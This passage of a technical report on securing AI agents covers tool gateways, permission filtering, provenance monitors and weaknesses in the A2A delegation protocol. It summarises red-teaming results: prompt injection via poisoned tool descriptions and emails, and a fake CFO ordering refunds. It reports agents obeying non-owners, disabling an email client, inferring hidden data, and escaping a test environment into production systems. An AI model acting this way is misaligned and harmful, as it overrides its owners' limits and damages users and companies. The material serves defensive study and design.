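5. The gateway removes any fields that the agent doesn't need from the reply, such as bank details, and returns the rest.
6. The gateway records the agent, the employee, the tool, the inputs, the decision and the time.

The company's rules for this agent might be:

| Tool | Rule |
|---|---|
| Search mail; read a message | Allow |
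| Look up a customer | Allow one customer number per call, up to 30 calls an hour |
| Save a draft | Allow if the recipient's address is in the customer database |
| Everything else, including sending mail and changing customer records | Leave off the list, and refuse any call |

These rules overlap with the limits on the agent's credentials, so if an administrator mistakenly loaded a key with full access into the gateway, the agent still couldn't change a customer record.

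### A gateway in production

Kumar and colleagues' system, which keeps users' tokens away from their agents, is a gateway of this kind. The paper doesn't name the company that runs it, but two of the three authors give PayPal email addresses. Before the gateway, each team that built an MCP server decided how to handle sign-in. Some required none because their servers were "internal only", some gave every caller the same API key, and a few used OAuth. To find out who had used a tool, and for whom, someone had to match logs from a dozen systems.

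The gateway treats people and automations differently. In the paper's example, an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise her unread mail, and a nightly job compiles a digest of her team's calendar. Both use the same Office 365 server at the same address, and the gateway tells them apart by their tokens. The employee's request runs under her name and reaches only her mailbox. The nightly job uses its own service account and can't get a token in anyone's name, because that requires that person to sign in.

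The sales-operations agent doesn't fit either group well, since it runs unattended but reads one employee's mail. The company could have customers send quote requests to a shared mailbox, which the agent could open under its own service account. Otherwise, the employee has to delegate access to her mailbox.

Some tools accept only a service account, even when a person makes the request. For these tools, checking who may use each service account keeps the gateway from becoming a confused deputy.

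The gateway controls who may use each tool, while the system that holds the records controls access to individual ones. This keeps the gateway's rules short, but it also lets a service account with access to the whole customer database read all of it, so the invented company needs rules on inputs as well.

Kumar and colleagues found the organisational work harder than the technical work, because the OAuth standards were mature but every server team had to agree to give up its own sign-in system. The gateway helped when security reviewers asked what every agent had done for every user in the previous month, since a single query of its log provided the answer. The paper reports no security tests, so evidence that gateways are effective has to come from experiments.

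### Hiding tools from the model

A simpler alternative to a gateway is to tell the model in its instructions which tools it may use. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compares the two approaches using 507 tools modelled on services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, each with a label such as "payments" or "analytics". Uppala wrote 200 tasks that tempted an agent to use a tool outside its role. In one, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000.

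Each model faced the tasks under three conditions. The table shows how often it chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | All tools, no guidance | All tools, with a written list of permitted ones | Permitted tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The design of the last condition guarantees its zeros. A filtering proxy removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model received it, so the model had none to choose. The proxy also checks each call, in case a model names a tool that wasn't on its list.

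The middle column is the main finding, but it probably overstates the problem because Uppala forced the models to choose a tool for every task. A follow-up allowed them to decline and included 100 requests that the permitted tools couldn't satisfy. Given only written instructions, Claude Haiku made no tool call for 99 of them, compared with 35 for Qwen and 13 for Llama. All three are small models, and larger ones may follow such instructions more reliably. A company would still have to test each new model, whereas the filter works the same way for all of them.

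On 140 legitimate requests, Llama succeeded more often with the filter than with written instructions (82.1% versus 77.9%), but Qwen succeeded less often (48.6% versus 60.7%). The proxy refused none of the permitted calls, so these differences came from how the models responded to a shorter list of tools.

### Checking who gave the instruction

Rules for each role only work if the gateway knows whose role applies. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents can get this wrong. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break live agents that ran on OpenClaw and had email accounts, a chat service and the ability to run commands. The paper describes eleven cases of failure, in which agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and accepted false identities. One agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole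 email client to protect a secret. The researchers were looking for failures, so the cases don't show how common they are. The agents also resisted some attempts, including one in which an agent refused to help fake an email's sender.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) classifies seven of the eleven cases as failures of identity or permission and presents a gateway designed to prevent them. The user's software signs each message with a secret key, and every tool call must include the identifier of the latest signed message. The gateway applies the permissions of whoever signed that message. An attacker in a shared chat can claim that the owner approved something but can't sign the message as the owner.

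Kodathala ran 15 models through eight attack scenarios based on the *Agents of Chaos* cases, five times each. A model failed a scenario if it made the dangerous call in any run. Anthropic's Fable 5 passed all eight, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each failed five. Opus 4.8, the most expensive model, failed four. With the gateway in place, no dangerous call reached a tool. Kodathala acknowledges that this was bound to happen, because the rules reserved those tools for owners and the gateway had information showing that the callers weren't owners.

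A comparison on nine of the *Agents of Chaos* cases shows more about what the signatures add. The full gateway blocked all nine attacks. A version that checked tools and inputs but not the sender blocked four. The other five used tools the owner needs, such as a command shell, so that version couldn't block the attacker without also blocking the owner. Kodathala wrote both versions, so this isn't a comparison with a rival product.

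The gateway did less well on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection. Kodathala tested two models on 20 combinations of task and attack, with a rule that allowed payments only to known payees. The gateway blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, including two password changes, but no attack achieved its goal without the gateway either. The rule also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which cut the success rate on ordinary tasks from 100% to 80%. A drop that large from one payment implies that there were only about five ordinary tasks.

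None of those seven blocks depended on the signatures. The malicious text reached the agent while it was working for the legitimate user, so a valid signature backed the calls. The sales-operations agent would have the same problem. No one is there to sign a message at 3 a.m., so the company would have to give the scheduler its own identity, and the agent would then act on a fraudulent email with that identity's permissions. This agent's protection has to come from the rules on tools and inputs.

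A much larger test supports such rules for payments. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) collected 4,371 attacks from a public contest, with prizes of up to $5,000, in which people tried to talk a payment agent at a simulated bank into sending them money. Uchibeke replayed the attacks on 14 models, with and without a check on each payment. At the three difficulty levels with a list of permitted recipients, the models sent money to someone not on the list in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check and in none of 69,297 runs with it.

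Many of those runs reuse messages from the same contestant, so they aren't independent. Uchibeke therefore counts the 790 contest sessions instead. When *n* independent trials produce no failures, the upper end of a 95% interval for the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which here is 3/790, or 0.38%. Uchibeke's company develops the check, but the full results and scoring code are public.

### Listing every tool or searching on demand

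Some gateways give the model a single list of every tool from every server, while others give it a few search tools for finding what it needs. *GATEWAYBENCH* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four gateways that list everything with three that search. Its main results use 450 of the benchmark's 524 tasks, in customer management, finance and travel. A third of the 450 are ordinary tasks and the rest are attacks. To imitate a large company, the researchers added up to 1,500 irrelevant tools from real MCP servers.

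The table gives the average for each type of gateway. An indirect attack hides its instructions in a tool or in data the agent reads. The last column shows the results with no irrelevant tools.

| Model and agent software | Gateway type | Ordinary tasks completed, no irrelevant tools | Ordinary tasks completed, 1,500 irrelevant tools | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | Lists all | 87.2% | 83.3% | 47.2% |
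| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | Searches | 85.1% | 85.6% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenAI Agents SDK | Lists all | 75.3% | 65.3% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenAI Agents SDK | Searches | 47.5% | 42.0% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | Lists all | 86.7% | 80.7% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | Searches | 71.8% | 68.0% | 15.6% |

The low attack rates for GPT-5.1 with search are partly due to the model's trouble using tools. With one search gateway, Enkrypt, GPT-5.1 often skipped the search and called tools that didn't exist. It completed only 23.3% of ordinary tasks in OpenAI's software, so it was unlikely to complete an attacker's task.

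The GPT-5.4 results are a fairer comparison. Search cut successful indirect attacks by about a third, and the two types of gateway completed ordinary tasks at nearly the same rate. Zheng and colleagues ran each test once, with 150 ordinary tasks per gateway, so each gateway's completion rate has a margin of error of five or six percentage points. The two-point differences between the types could be due to chance.

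Almost all of the reduction was in attacks from malicious tools. A model that searches sees fewer tool descriptions, so it is less likely to read a poisoned one. The share of attacks that succeeded also varied by gateway, from 38.0% with Enkrypt to 21.3% with Bifrost, which shortens the descriptions and can cut off the malicious text. When the malicious instructions were in data that the agent read, the two types did about equally badly. Search would therefore not protect the sales-operations agent from a fraudulent email.

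Searching for tools makes tasks slower when there are few tools and faster when there are many. With GPT-5.4 and no irrelevant tools, a task took an average of 20.8 seconds with the full tool list and 30.1 seconds with search. With 1,500 irrelevant tools, it took 64.1 seconds with the list and 38.7 seconds with search. The list was then so long that the model processed about 233,000 tokens (short pieces of text) at every step, compared with about 12,600 with search.

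A company that filters tools by role may not need tool search. The sales-operations agent has four tools, which fit easily in a list. Search is more useful for a general assistant that may use hundreds, which is why Kumar and colleagues' gateway includes it. Either way, a company still has to write access rules. When Zheng and colleagues tested the gateways with their default settings, even the best one let through 21.3% of indirect attacks on GPT-5.4.

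### Calls that go around the gateway

A gateway can only check the calls it receives. Kodathala connected the gateway to two agent programs that also had their own tools for running commands, opening files and fetching web pages. The model used the built-in tools for the sensitive action and never called the gateway. The sales-operations agent could also bypass the gateway, because a Python script can open its own connection to the database if it finds a copy of a working key. The agent also sends messages to the supplier's agent over A2A, which a gateway for MCP calls doesn't cover.

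Three safeguards reduce this risk:

- Turn off any built-in tool that does the same job as a tool behind the gateway. Kodathala provides a program that searches an agent's settings for such overlaps. It needs to run regularly, since a user or an update can turn a tool back on.
- Restrict the agent's outbound traffic so that it can connect only to the gateway. This is hard on the employee's workstation because she needs the web for her own work. The company could run the agent on a separate server, without access to anyone's files.
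- Keep all secrets at the gateway. A call that goes around it then arrives without a credential, and the service refuses it.

Kodathala considers the last of these the strongest. It doesn't protect resources that don't require a credential, such as files on the agent's own machine or an internal MCP server without sign-in. It also fails if any key issued before the move still works.

### Harmful calls that the rules allow

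The gateway would still accept a draft quote with a fraudulent 40% discount, because the tool and the recipient are both permitted.

The contest data contain many such cases. At one level, the agent could pay only one recipient, and models without the check requested a payment in 79.4% of runs. For 809 of the 1,293 attacks at that level, all 14 models paid. The money always went to the permitted recipient, so Uchibeke doesn't count these payments as violations. The check confirms that the recipient is on the list but doesn't verify that the bank's customer owes the money.

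A gateway can check more when tools are better designed. If the draft tool took the product, quantity and price as separate fields instead of free text, the gateway could compare the price with the price list and refuse a discount that isn't in the customer's record.

A gateway can also limit the damage from permitted calls by removing sensitive data from the replies. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, tested a proxy that does this. The researchers work at Redpanda, a data-software company that runs a fuller version of the proxy in production. They gave four models 71 tasks on simulations of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for tracking work. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, if an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or if a forbidden change went through.

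Written rules cut the share of answers that contained a protected value from 27.5% to 3.7%, but protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of trials, compared with 55.1% without rules. Adding the proxy to the written rules reduced the overall failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%.

The remaining leaks came from inference. In four trials with the proxy, the model worked out a hidden email address from the person's name and the company's usual address format. In another, it searched a hidden email field for different words and reported how many records matched each. Every search was permitted, but together the counts revealed something about the hidden values.

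### Harmful sequences of permitted calls

The limit of 30 lookups an hour has a similar weakness. An agent can stay within it on every call and still copy 720 customer records a day, or a database of 5,000 customers in a week. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a comparable problem with a rule that caps each transfer at ten credits regardless of earlier transfers. The invented company could add a daily limit based on the number of quotes the agent normally prepares.

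Totals are easy to track, but some sequences of tool calls are harmful because of where the data came from. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A malicious note from a supplier leads the agent to copy the full invoice lines into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but sending the file would break the user's restriction.

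The researchers built a monitor that records where each file came from. A new file inherits the history of everything the agent read to make it, so the monitor can connect report.csv with the invoice lines. The monitor then blocks any proposed action that breaks the user's original restriction or involves a file with an incomplete history.

They tested the monitor with two small open models, each in 120 runs that contained an attack. It cut the number of runs with a forbidden result from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. With the monitor, each model also completed four fewer of its 120 ordinary runs. In a separate test, the monitor detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. Without its memory of those steps, it detected only 16, which suggests that a gateway that checks each call alone would miss most violations of this kind.

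*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) uses real MCP servers and scripted calls to compare several ways to stop an agent from leaking a secret through a permitted tool.

| Method | Agent sends the secret to a permitted outside address | Agent reads the secret, then sends an unrelated note |
|---|---|---|
| Check each call separately | Sent | Sent |
| Block outside messages once the agent has read a secret | Blocked | Blocked |
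| Give the agent a sealed reference to the secret, not its text | Blocked | Sent |

Sealed references look best here, but they only work when the model doesn't have to read the data. The agent can pass a reference to a file from one tool to another without seeing the contents. The sales-operations agent could handle a customer's bank details this way, but it has to read the customer's order. Sealed references also don't help if the agent already has the secret from another source. None of the methods worked when someone had forgotten to label the data as secret.

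### Delay, refused work and failures

The checks themselves are fast. These figures come from different tests, so they show only the rough scale.

| Check | Added delay |
|---|---|
| Kodathala's rules on roles and inputs | At most 0.03 milliseconds |
| Liu's access list, when copying a file | 0.03 to 0.10 milliseconds |
| Uppala's filter, when listing tools | 1.5 milliseconds (median) |
| Hossain and colleagues' history check | 24 milliseconds (median) |
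| Open Agent Passport, an open standard for such checks | 53 milliseconds (median) |

The last figure comes from *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026). In Kodathala's tests, a single call to a language model took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds, so even ten checks of 53 milliseconds each would be hard to notice. Search can be much slower. Zheng and colleagues found that tool calls through Enkrypt averaged up to 5.4 seconds with GPT-5.4 because each search returned long lists.

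Refused work is a more serious problem. In one of Liu's experiments, agents completed 68 of 69 ordinary tasks without controls and 60 of 68 with an access list. That list allowed only the changes in a model solution to each task, which is stricter than most companies would be. In Millstone and colleagues' test, the share of tasks completed fell from 79.1% to 60.9% with the proxy. But the researchers had chosen tasks that would trigger the rules, and only five of the 71 should have passed through unchanged, so everyday work would probably suffer less. The invented company could spend a few weeks recording which calls its rules would refuse, then correct the rules before it starts blocking calls.

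A gateway can also hold a doubtful call until a person approves it, but people approve many requests that they shouldn't. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. The volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when shown an ordinary approval prompt, 32.5% when shown a full log of the agent's earlier steps, and 24.2% when shown a short statement of what the action would do. The difference between the log and the statement could be due to chance, but both did far better than the ordinary prompt. The log and the statement also took about twice as long to read as the prompt. In an office where nearly all requests are harmless, people would probably pay less attention than these volunteers did. Calls held overnight would also have to wait until someone could review them in the morning.

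The gateway is also a single point of failure. If it stops working, every agent behind it loses its tools. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) recommends that, when the rules or the log are unavailable, a system refuse any call that would change something. The sales-operations agent would therefore send quotes late during an outage. Letting agents connect directly to their tools in an outage would avoid that delay, but it would also give attackers a reason to cause one.

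A second copy of the gateway reduces the risk of an outage, but the two copies have to share their records. If each counts lookups separately, an agent limited to 30 an hour can make 60. Kodathala warns that an attacker could similarly reuse a signed message by sending it to the copy that hasn't seen it.

An intruder in the gateway is worse than an outage, because the gateway holds every agent's credentials and can change the log. Intruders can get in through the gateway's own software. Kodathala cites an incident in which attackers put a backdoor into LiteLLM, one of the seven gateways in Zheng and colleagues' comparison. The tampered versions were on the main public index of Python packages for three hours and were downloaded about 47,000 times in that period. A company should therefore review and pin its gateway's software at least as carefully as any MCP server behind it, and send a copy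 of the log to a separate system that the gateway can't alter.

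## Controlling what agents delegate to other agents

The gateway checks the sales-operations agent's tool calls but not its A2A messages to the supplier's agent. In that exchange, the invented company controls only which agents it contacts, what it tells them and which credentials it presents.

### One quote request, step by step

Suppose a customer wants 40 chairs that the company doesn't stock. Under version 1.0 of A2A, the request to the supplier could go like this:

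1. The agent downloads the supplier's Agent Card, which lists a skill called "Prepare quotes".
2. The agent gets an access token from the supplier's authorization server. A2A doesn't define this step. As Red Hat (2025) explains, the client obtains its credentials separately and sends them in the header of each web request, not in the message. The supplier's server must check them every time.
3. The agent sends a message asking for a price and a delivery date. The supplier's agent opens a task and returns a task ID and a context ID, which groups related tasks into one conversation.
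4. The supplier's agent needs to know the colour. It changes the task's state to "input required" and asks. The sales-operations agent answers with the same two IDs.
5. The supplier's agent wants to read the company's delivery calendar, which it has no permission to open. It changes the state to "authorization required" and explains what it needs. The company can grant the request, negotiate or refuse.
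6. The supplier's agent attaches the quote as an artifact and marks the task as completed. The sales-operations agent copies the price into a draft for the employee.

By default, the request in step 3 stays open until the task finishes or pauses. The client can ask for an immediate reply instead and check the task later, which suits an agent that runs for a few minutes each hour. The company then doesn't have to open a web address to outside connections so that the supplier can send updates.

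Nobody can approve step 5 at 3 a.m., and A2A sets no time limit on the pause, so the task could wait indefinitely.

| Stage | What the sales-operations agent receives | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Card | Skills, address, sign-in methods | Whether the supplier's agent has those skills |
| Task | An ID and a state | The model, the tools and any other agents involved |
| Question or authorization request | An explanation in plain language | Whether the supplier's agent or another agent behind it is asking |
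| Result | The quote | How the agent arrived at the price, and who now has the details |

The model also reads the card, the questions and the quote, so any of them could contain a prompt injection.

### How A2ABreak searched the specification

Lotfi and colleagues looked for weaknesses in A2A's rules, not in any company's software. Their tool, A2ABreak, assumes that all parties follow every rule and turn on every optional safeguard. It works in three stages:

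1. Language models break the version 1.0.0 specification into 929 statements and check each one against the original text.
2. The tool selects the 283 statements that describe a state or a change of state. It combines them into a map of the situations an exchange can be in and the permitted moves between them. After the tool removes duplicates, the map has 37 states and 76 transitions.
3. Models search the map for permitted moves that would defeat one of A2A's own security goals, then try to refute each attack they find.

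Five runs produced 17 candidate weaknesses. The automatic check rejected one, and three of the researchers reviewed the other 16. They confirmed 11, found one duplicate and rejected four because an existing rule would prevent the attack. Excluding the duplicate, the tool's precision was 11/15, or 73.3%. Claude Opus 4.6, working from the specification without the map, proposed nine attacks in two runs, and none passed the same checks.

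The paper also gives an F1 score of 84.6%, which implies a recall of 100%:

F1 = 2 × 0.733 × 1 / (0.733 + 1) ≈ 0.846

That recall means only that the automatic check kept every candidate the reviewers would have confirmed. A2A may have other weaknesses that the tool never flagged. In a test on 14 other protocols, the tool recovered 104 of 108 known states but only 210 of 297 known transitions, so it may have missed parts of A2A too. The expert reviewers also developed the tool, and an outside panel might have judged some cases differently.

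The 11 weaknesses include updates that continue after access ends and agents that wait for each other in a circle. Lotfi and colleagues describe three others in detail and propose adding an element to the protocol for each.

### No owner for a conversation

A2A assigns each task to the client that created it but doesn't do the same for contexts. Suppose a competitor of the example company buys from the same supplier and has its own valid login. If the competitor learns the context ID of the company's conversation, it can send a message with that ID and no task ID, asking for a summary of the prices discussed so far. The supplier's server must reject a context ID that doesn't match the task ID, but this message has no task ID to check. The server may then open a new task in the company's conversation and answer from the history.

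The competitor could also add false information, such as a claim that the buyer has accepted a higher price. The supplier's agent might then use that information in the company's next quote.

The attacker has to know the context ID, which is hard to guess if the server generates a long random one. But A2A also lets servers accept IDs that clients choose, and a client might choose a guessable one such as "quote-1042". IDs can leak through logs too. In one design that Microsoft evaluated, a coordinating agent sends only the context ID, and the receiving agent uses it to fetch the conversation from a shared store. Such a store needs its own check on who may read each conversation.

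The proposed fix is for the server to record who created each context and refuse access to anyone else unless the creator has shared it. A supplier can add this check today. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from an open-source project on agent identity, the specification already requires an authorization check on every operation. Lotfi and colleagues interpret the same rules as covering only tasks. Because both readings are possible, the company can't assume that its supplier makes the check, but it can limit the damage by starting a new context for each customer.

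### No record of the original user

In A2A, each agent can identify only the agent that contacted it. Suppose the supplier's agent passes the delivery to a courier's agent, which then requests read access to the company's calendar. The request goes back through the supplier's agent to the sales-operations agent, which shows it to the employee. A2A has no standard field that identifies the courier or shows how many agents the request passed through. The system that issues the calendar token doesn't get this information either.

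The A2A specification recommends sending credentials directly to the agent that needs them, because every agent in a chain can read a credential that travels in the messages. But the employee learns where to send the token only from the request she receives, and a dishonest supplier's agent could have replaced the courier's address in that request with its own. That agent could then keep the token and use it after the delivery.

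Lotfi and colleagues propose that every authorization request include a signed record identifying the original user and every agent in the delegation chain. The record could use OAuth token exchange. They also propose that the credential work at only one service and only for the agent that holds a matching key, so that an intermediary can't use a copy. They argue that the protocol has to require the record, because one agent that drops it breaks the chain for all the agents after it. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying delegation across several agents.

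### What a signed Agent Card proves

The skills listed on an Agent Card are the publisher's own claims. Without breaking any A2A rule, a dishonest agent could advertise customs clearance, accept a task containing confidential shipping data, copy the data and return invented paperwork.

A supplier can sign an agent's card and still lie about the agent's skills. To sign the card, the supplier converts it to a standard form and uses a private key. The client converts its copy in the same way and checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if someone altered the card on the way. AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for a kit for building agents, explains that an altered card could redirect requests to another host or remove a sign-in requirement. A valid signature shows only that whoever controls the key published exactly this card.

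The check also depends on where the client gets the key. A card can contain a link to its own public key, so an attacker can write a fake card, sign it and link to the attacker's key, and the signature will pass the check. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* therefore recommends a policy on which issuers to accept, how to obtain their keys and how to handle revoked keys.

Signing a card stops some attacks if the key comes from a trusted source. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* warns about agents that imitate legitimate ones. Ghumare describes a version in which the fake card copies a trusted card and changes only the address. The client would detect that change if it checked the signature. Both signing and checking are optional, however, so a company has to make sure that its own client checks signatures.

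Lotfi and colleagues propose that a third party sign statements about an agent's skills. For example, a trade body might confirm that an agent belongs to a licensed customs broker. Before sending a sensitive task, the client would check the statement with the trade body's key, which it would get from its own settings, never from the card. This would make the trade body accountable for the claim, but it wouldn't show how the agent behaves on a given day.

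The A2A Project's experimental *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* uses similar third-party credentials in the other direction, letting the agent that receives a task ask the client to present them. The supplier could use it to check that the invented company is an authorised dealer, but it wouldn't help the company check the supplier.

### Formal checks and the maintainers' response

Lotfi and colleagues checked all three repairs with software that searches a simplified model of the protocol for a way to break a stated rule. They used Alloy for context ownership and signed skill statements, and TLA+ for the record of delegation. Each search found a successful attack against A2A's existing protections, but the rule held after they added the repair. They haven't yet verified their proposals for the other eight weaknesses or tested how well any of the repairs work with existing A2A software.

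The researchers reported the context and delegation problems to A2A's maintainers, and the project's Technical Steering Committee is working with the researchers on changes to the specification. A contributor, amit-raut, had separately found a version of the context problem in working code, reporting in *fix(security): SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection* that version 0.3.25 of A2A's Python kit accepted a context ID without checking its owner. The proposed fix was still awaiting acceptance in May 2026.

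In August 2026, AGNTCY described a new section on authorization requests in the specification's working draft. Under this section, the "authorization required" state doesn't itself permit anything, and an agent must not assume that a credential it received during one pause also covers later messages. The draft leaves it to implementers, credential issuers or extensions to define what an approval covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. It also doesn't identify the original user.

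Whether these gaps count as flaws depends partly on the definition. A2A treats agents as ordinary business applications and, by design, leaves authorization to each operator. Lotfi and colleagues count an omission as a weakness if the specification states a security goal but provides no way to meet it. The invented company has the same practical problem under either view, because it can't inspect the supplier's systems to see whether anyone has filled the gaps.

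### Controls available today

The company doesn't have to wait for a new version of A2A. It can apply these controls now:

1. **Keep a list of permitted partner agents.** A2A has no standard registry, according to Ghumare, so the company needs its own. Each entry in the agent register should give the partner's exact web address, the purpose and a contact who can stop the agent at night. The agent must not add partners it finds while working.
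2. **Get keys from a trusted source.** The supplier can provide its signing key when the two companies sign their contract. The client then accepts only that key, whatever link the card contains.
3. **Use a separate token for each partner.** The token should expire quickly and work only at that supplier's agent. If the supplier offers separate permissions for quotes and orders, the company should request only the first.
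4. **Limit the number of hops.** For a quote, one is enough: the supplier's agent may not pass the task to an agent at another company without permission.
5. **Send as little data as possible.** The supplier needs the product code, quantity, delivery region and date. It doesn't need the customer's name or the email thread. The A2A Project's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* also advises against including or requesting unnecessarily sensitive information.
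6. **Never forward credentials through another agent.** The sales-operations agent should refuse any authorization request it can't meet within its own permissions. If the courier really needs the calendar, an employee can contact the courier through a known address and arrange access directly.
7. **Put the limits in the contract.** It should cover onward delegation, how long the supplier keeps the data, how quickly it reports a breach and who pays if an agent makes a mistake.

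The third control can involve a lot of administration because someone normally has to register each agent with each partner's authorization server. Five agents and 20 partners require 100 registrations. If the partners accept client ID metadata documents, which MCP also recommends, the company can instead publish one document for each of its five agents.

The fourth control matters because copies of the data can multiply. If every agent passes the task to three others, one agent has the details after the first hop, four after the second and 13 after the third. A2A messages have no standard hop counter, and the company can't see what the supplier's agent does next, so it has to rely mainly on the contract to limit outside agents. It can enforce a limit among its own agents.

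The contract also matters because the law on agents' mistakes is unsettled. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. Ordinary contract and data protection law still applies, but a dispute over a wrong price will be easier to resolve if the companies have already agreed whether an agent's quote is binding. They should also agree to keep task IDs in their logs, because each company records only its own part of the work and a shared ID lets them match the records after an incident.

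### What an A2A gateway can enforce

Some gateways can process A2A messages as well as MCP calls. How much they can enforce depends on what the messages contain.

| Control | What a gateway can do |
|---|---|
| Permitted partners | Block requests to every other address |
| Trusted keys | Check card signatures against keys that an administrator has chosen |
| Separate tokens | Attach the right token for each partner, whose server still has to check it |
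| Hop limit | Count hops between the company's own agents |
| Minimal data | Remove forbidden fields from structured data, but miss some details in free text |
| No forwarded credentials | Block text that looks like a known type of key or token |
| Contract terms | Keep a log that may help to show a breach |

Checking the address on a card matters even when the card comes from a known partner. Besides the context problem, amit-raut found that the Python kit used the address without checking it, so a malicious card could direct an agent's requests to a machine inside the company's own network.

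The main limitation is that an A2A request has no field for the skill the client wants to use, so the supplier's agent has to work it out from the text. If the sales-operations agent sent "Please order 40 chairs" instead of asking for a price, the message would go to the same address in the same format. AGNTCY explains that a gateway rule allowing quotes but not orders would have nothing reliable to check, whereas an MCP call contains the name of the tool.

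AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the client declares the skill, action and resources it intends to use. The receiving agent would treat the declaration as a limit and refuse any work beyond it. The declaration could never give the client extra permissions, since otherwise any client could grant itself access by declaring it. The extension doesn't exist yet. For now, the safest arrangement is a token that the supplier's ordering system won't accept.

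A gateway feature can also conflict with one of the controls. MuleSoft's *A2A In-Task Authorization Code Policy* describes a rule that checks the message body of each request for a second access token and returns an authorization request if there isn't one. This can work between two agents that trust each other, but if the receiving agent forwards the whole message, the next agent gets the token too.

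### Use in production and known attacks

Ghumare reports that more than 150 organisations back A2A, but that backing could range from a public endorsement to a product in daily use. *A2A Protocol v1.0*, a page on the personal website josenobile.pages.dev, names Tyson Foods, Gordon Food Service, S&P Global Market Intelligence, ServiceNow and Adobe as companies with A2A in production, and lists Microsoft, Amazon and Google among the cloud providers that support it. A personal website is weak evidence that the named companies use A2A in production, and the list doesn't show how many of their agents exchange tasks with other companies.

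Many systems are still moving to version 1.0 of A2A. The JavaScript kit reached it in July 2026, four months after the specification, according to Ghumare. Corti, which sells AI agents and tools for healthcare, still uses version 0.3 in its current interface, according to its *What is the A2A Protocol*. MuleSoft's gateway rule also uses version 0.3. A server treats a request without a version number as version 0.3, so the company should set its client to request 1.0 and not fall back automatically. Version 1.0 also specifies exactly how to sign and check a card, which matters if the company relies on signatures.

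Most of the evidence of danger comes from analysis. Lotfi and colleagues derived their 11 weaknesses from the specification, and amit-raut confirmed two flaws in a software kit. Neither result measures how often attackers use such weaknesses against companies. AGNTCY cites an OpenAI security evaluation in which agents trying to complete a benchmark escaped their test environment and reached production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The incident shows how far an agent may go to finish a legitimate task, but AGNTCY doesn't attribute it to A2A.

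The Drift theft is a closer comparison for the invented company, even though it didn't involve A2A. In that theft, an intruder used a supplier's access to its customers' data. If the sales-operations agent sends only a product code, a quantity, a region and a date, with a token that works nowhere else, an intruder at the chair supplier would get very little.
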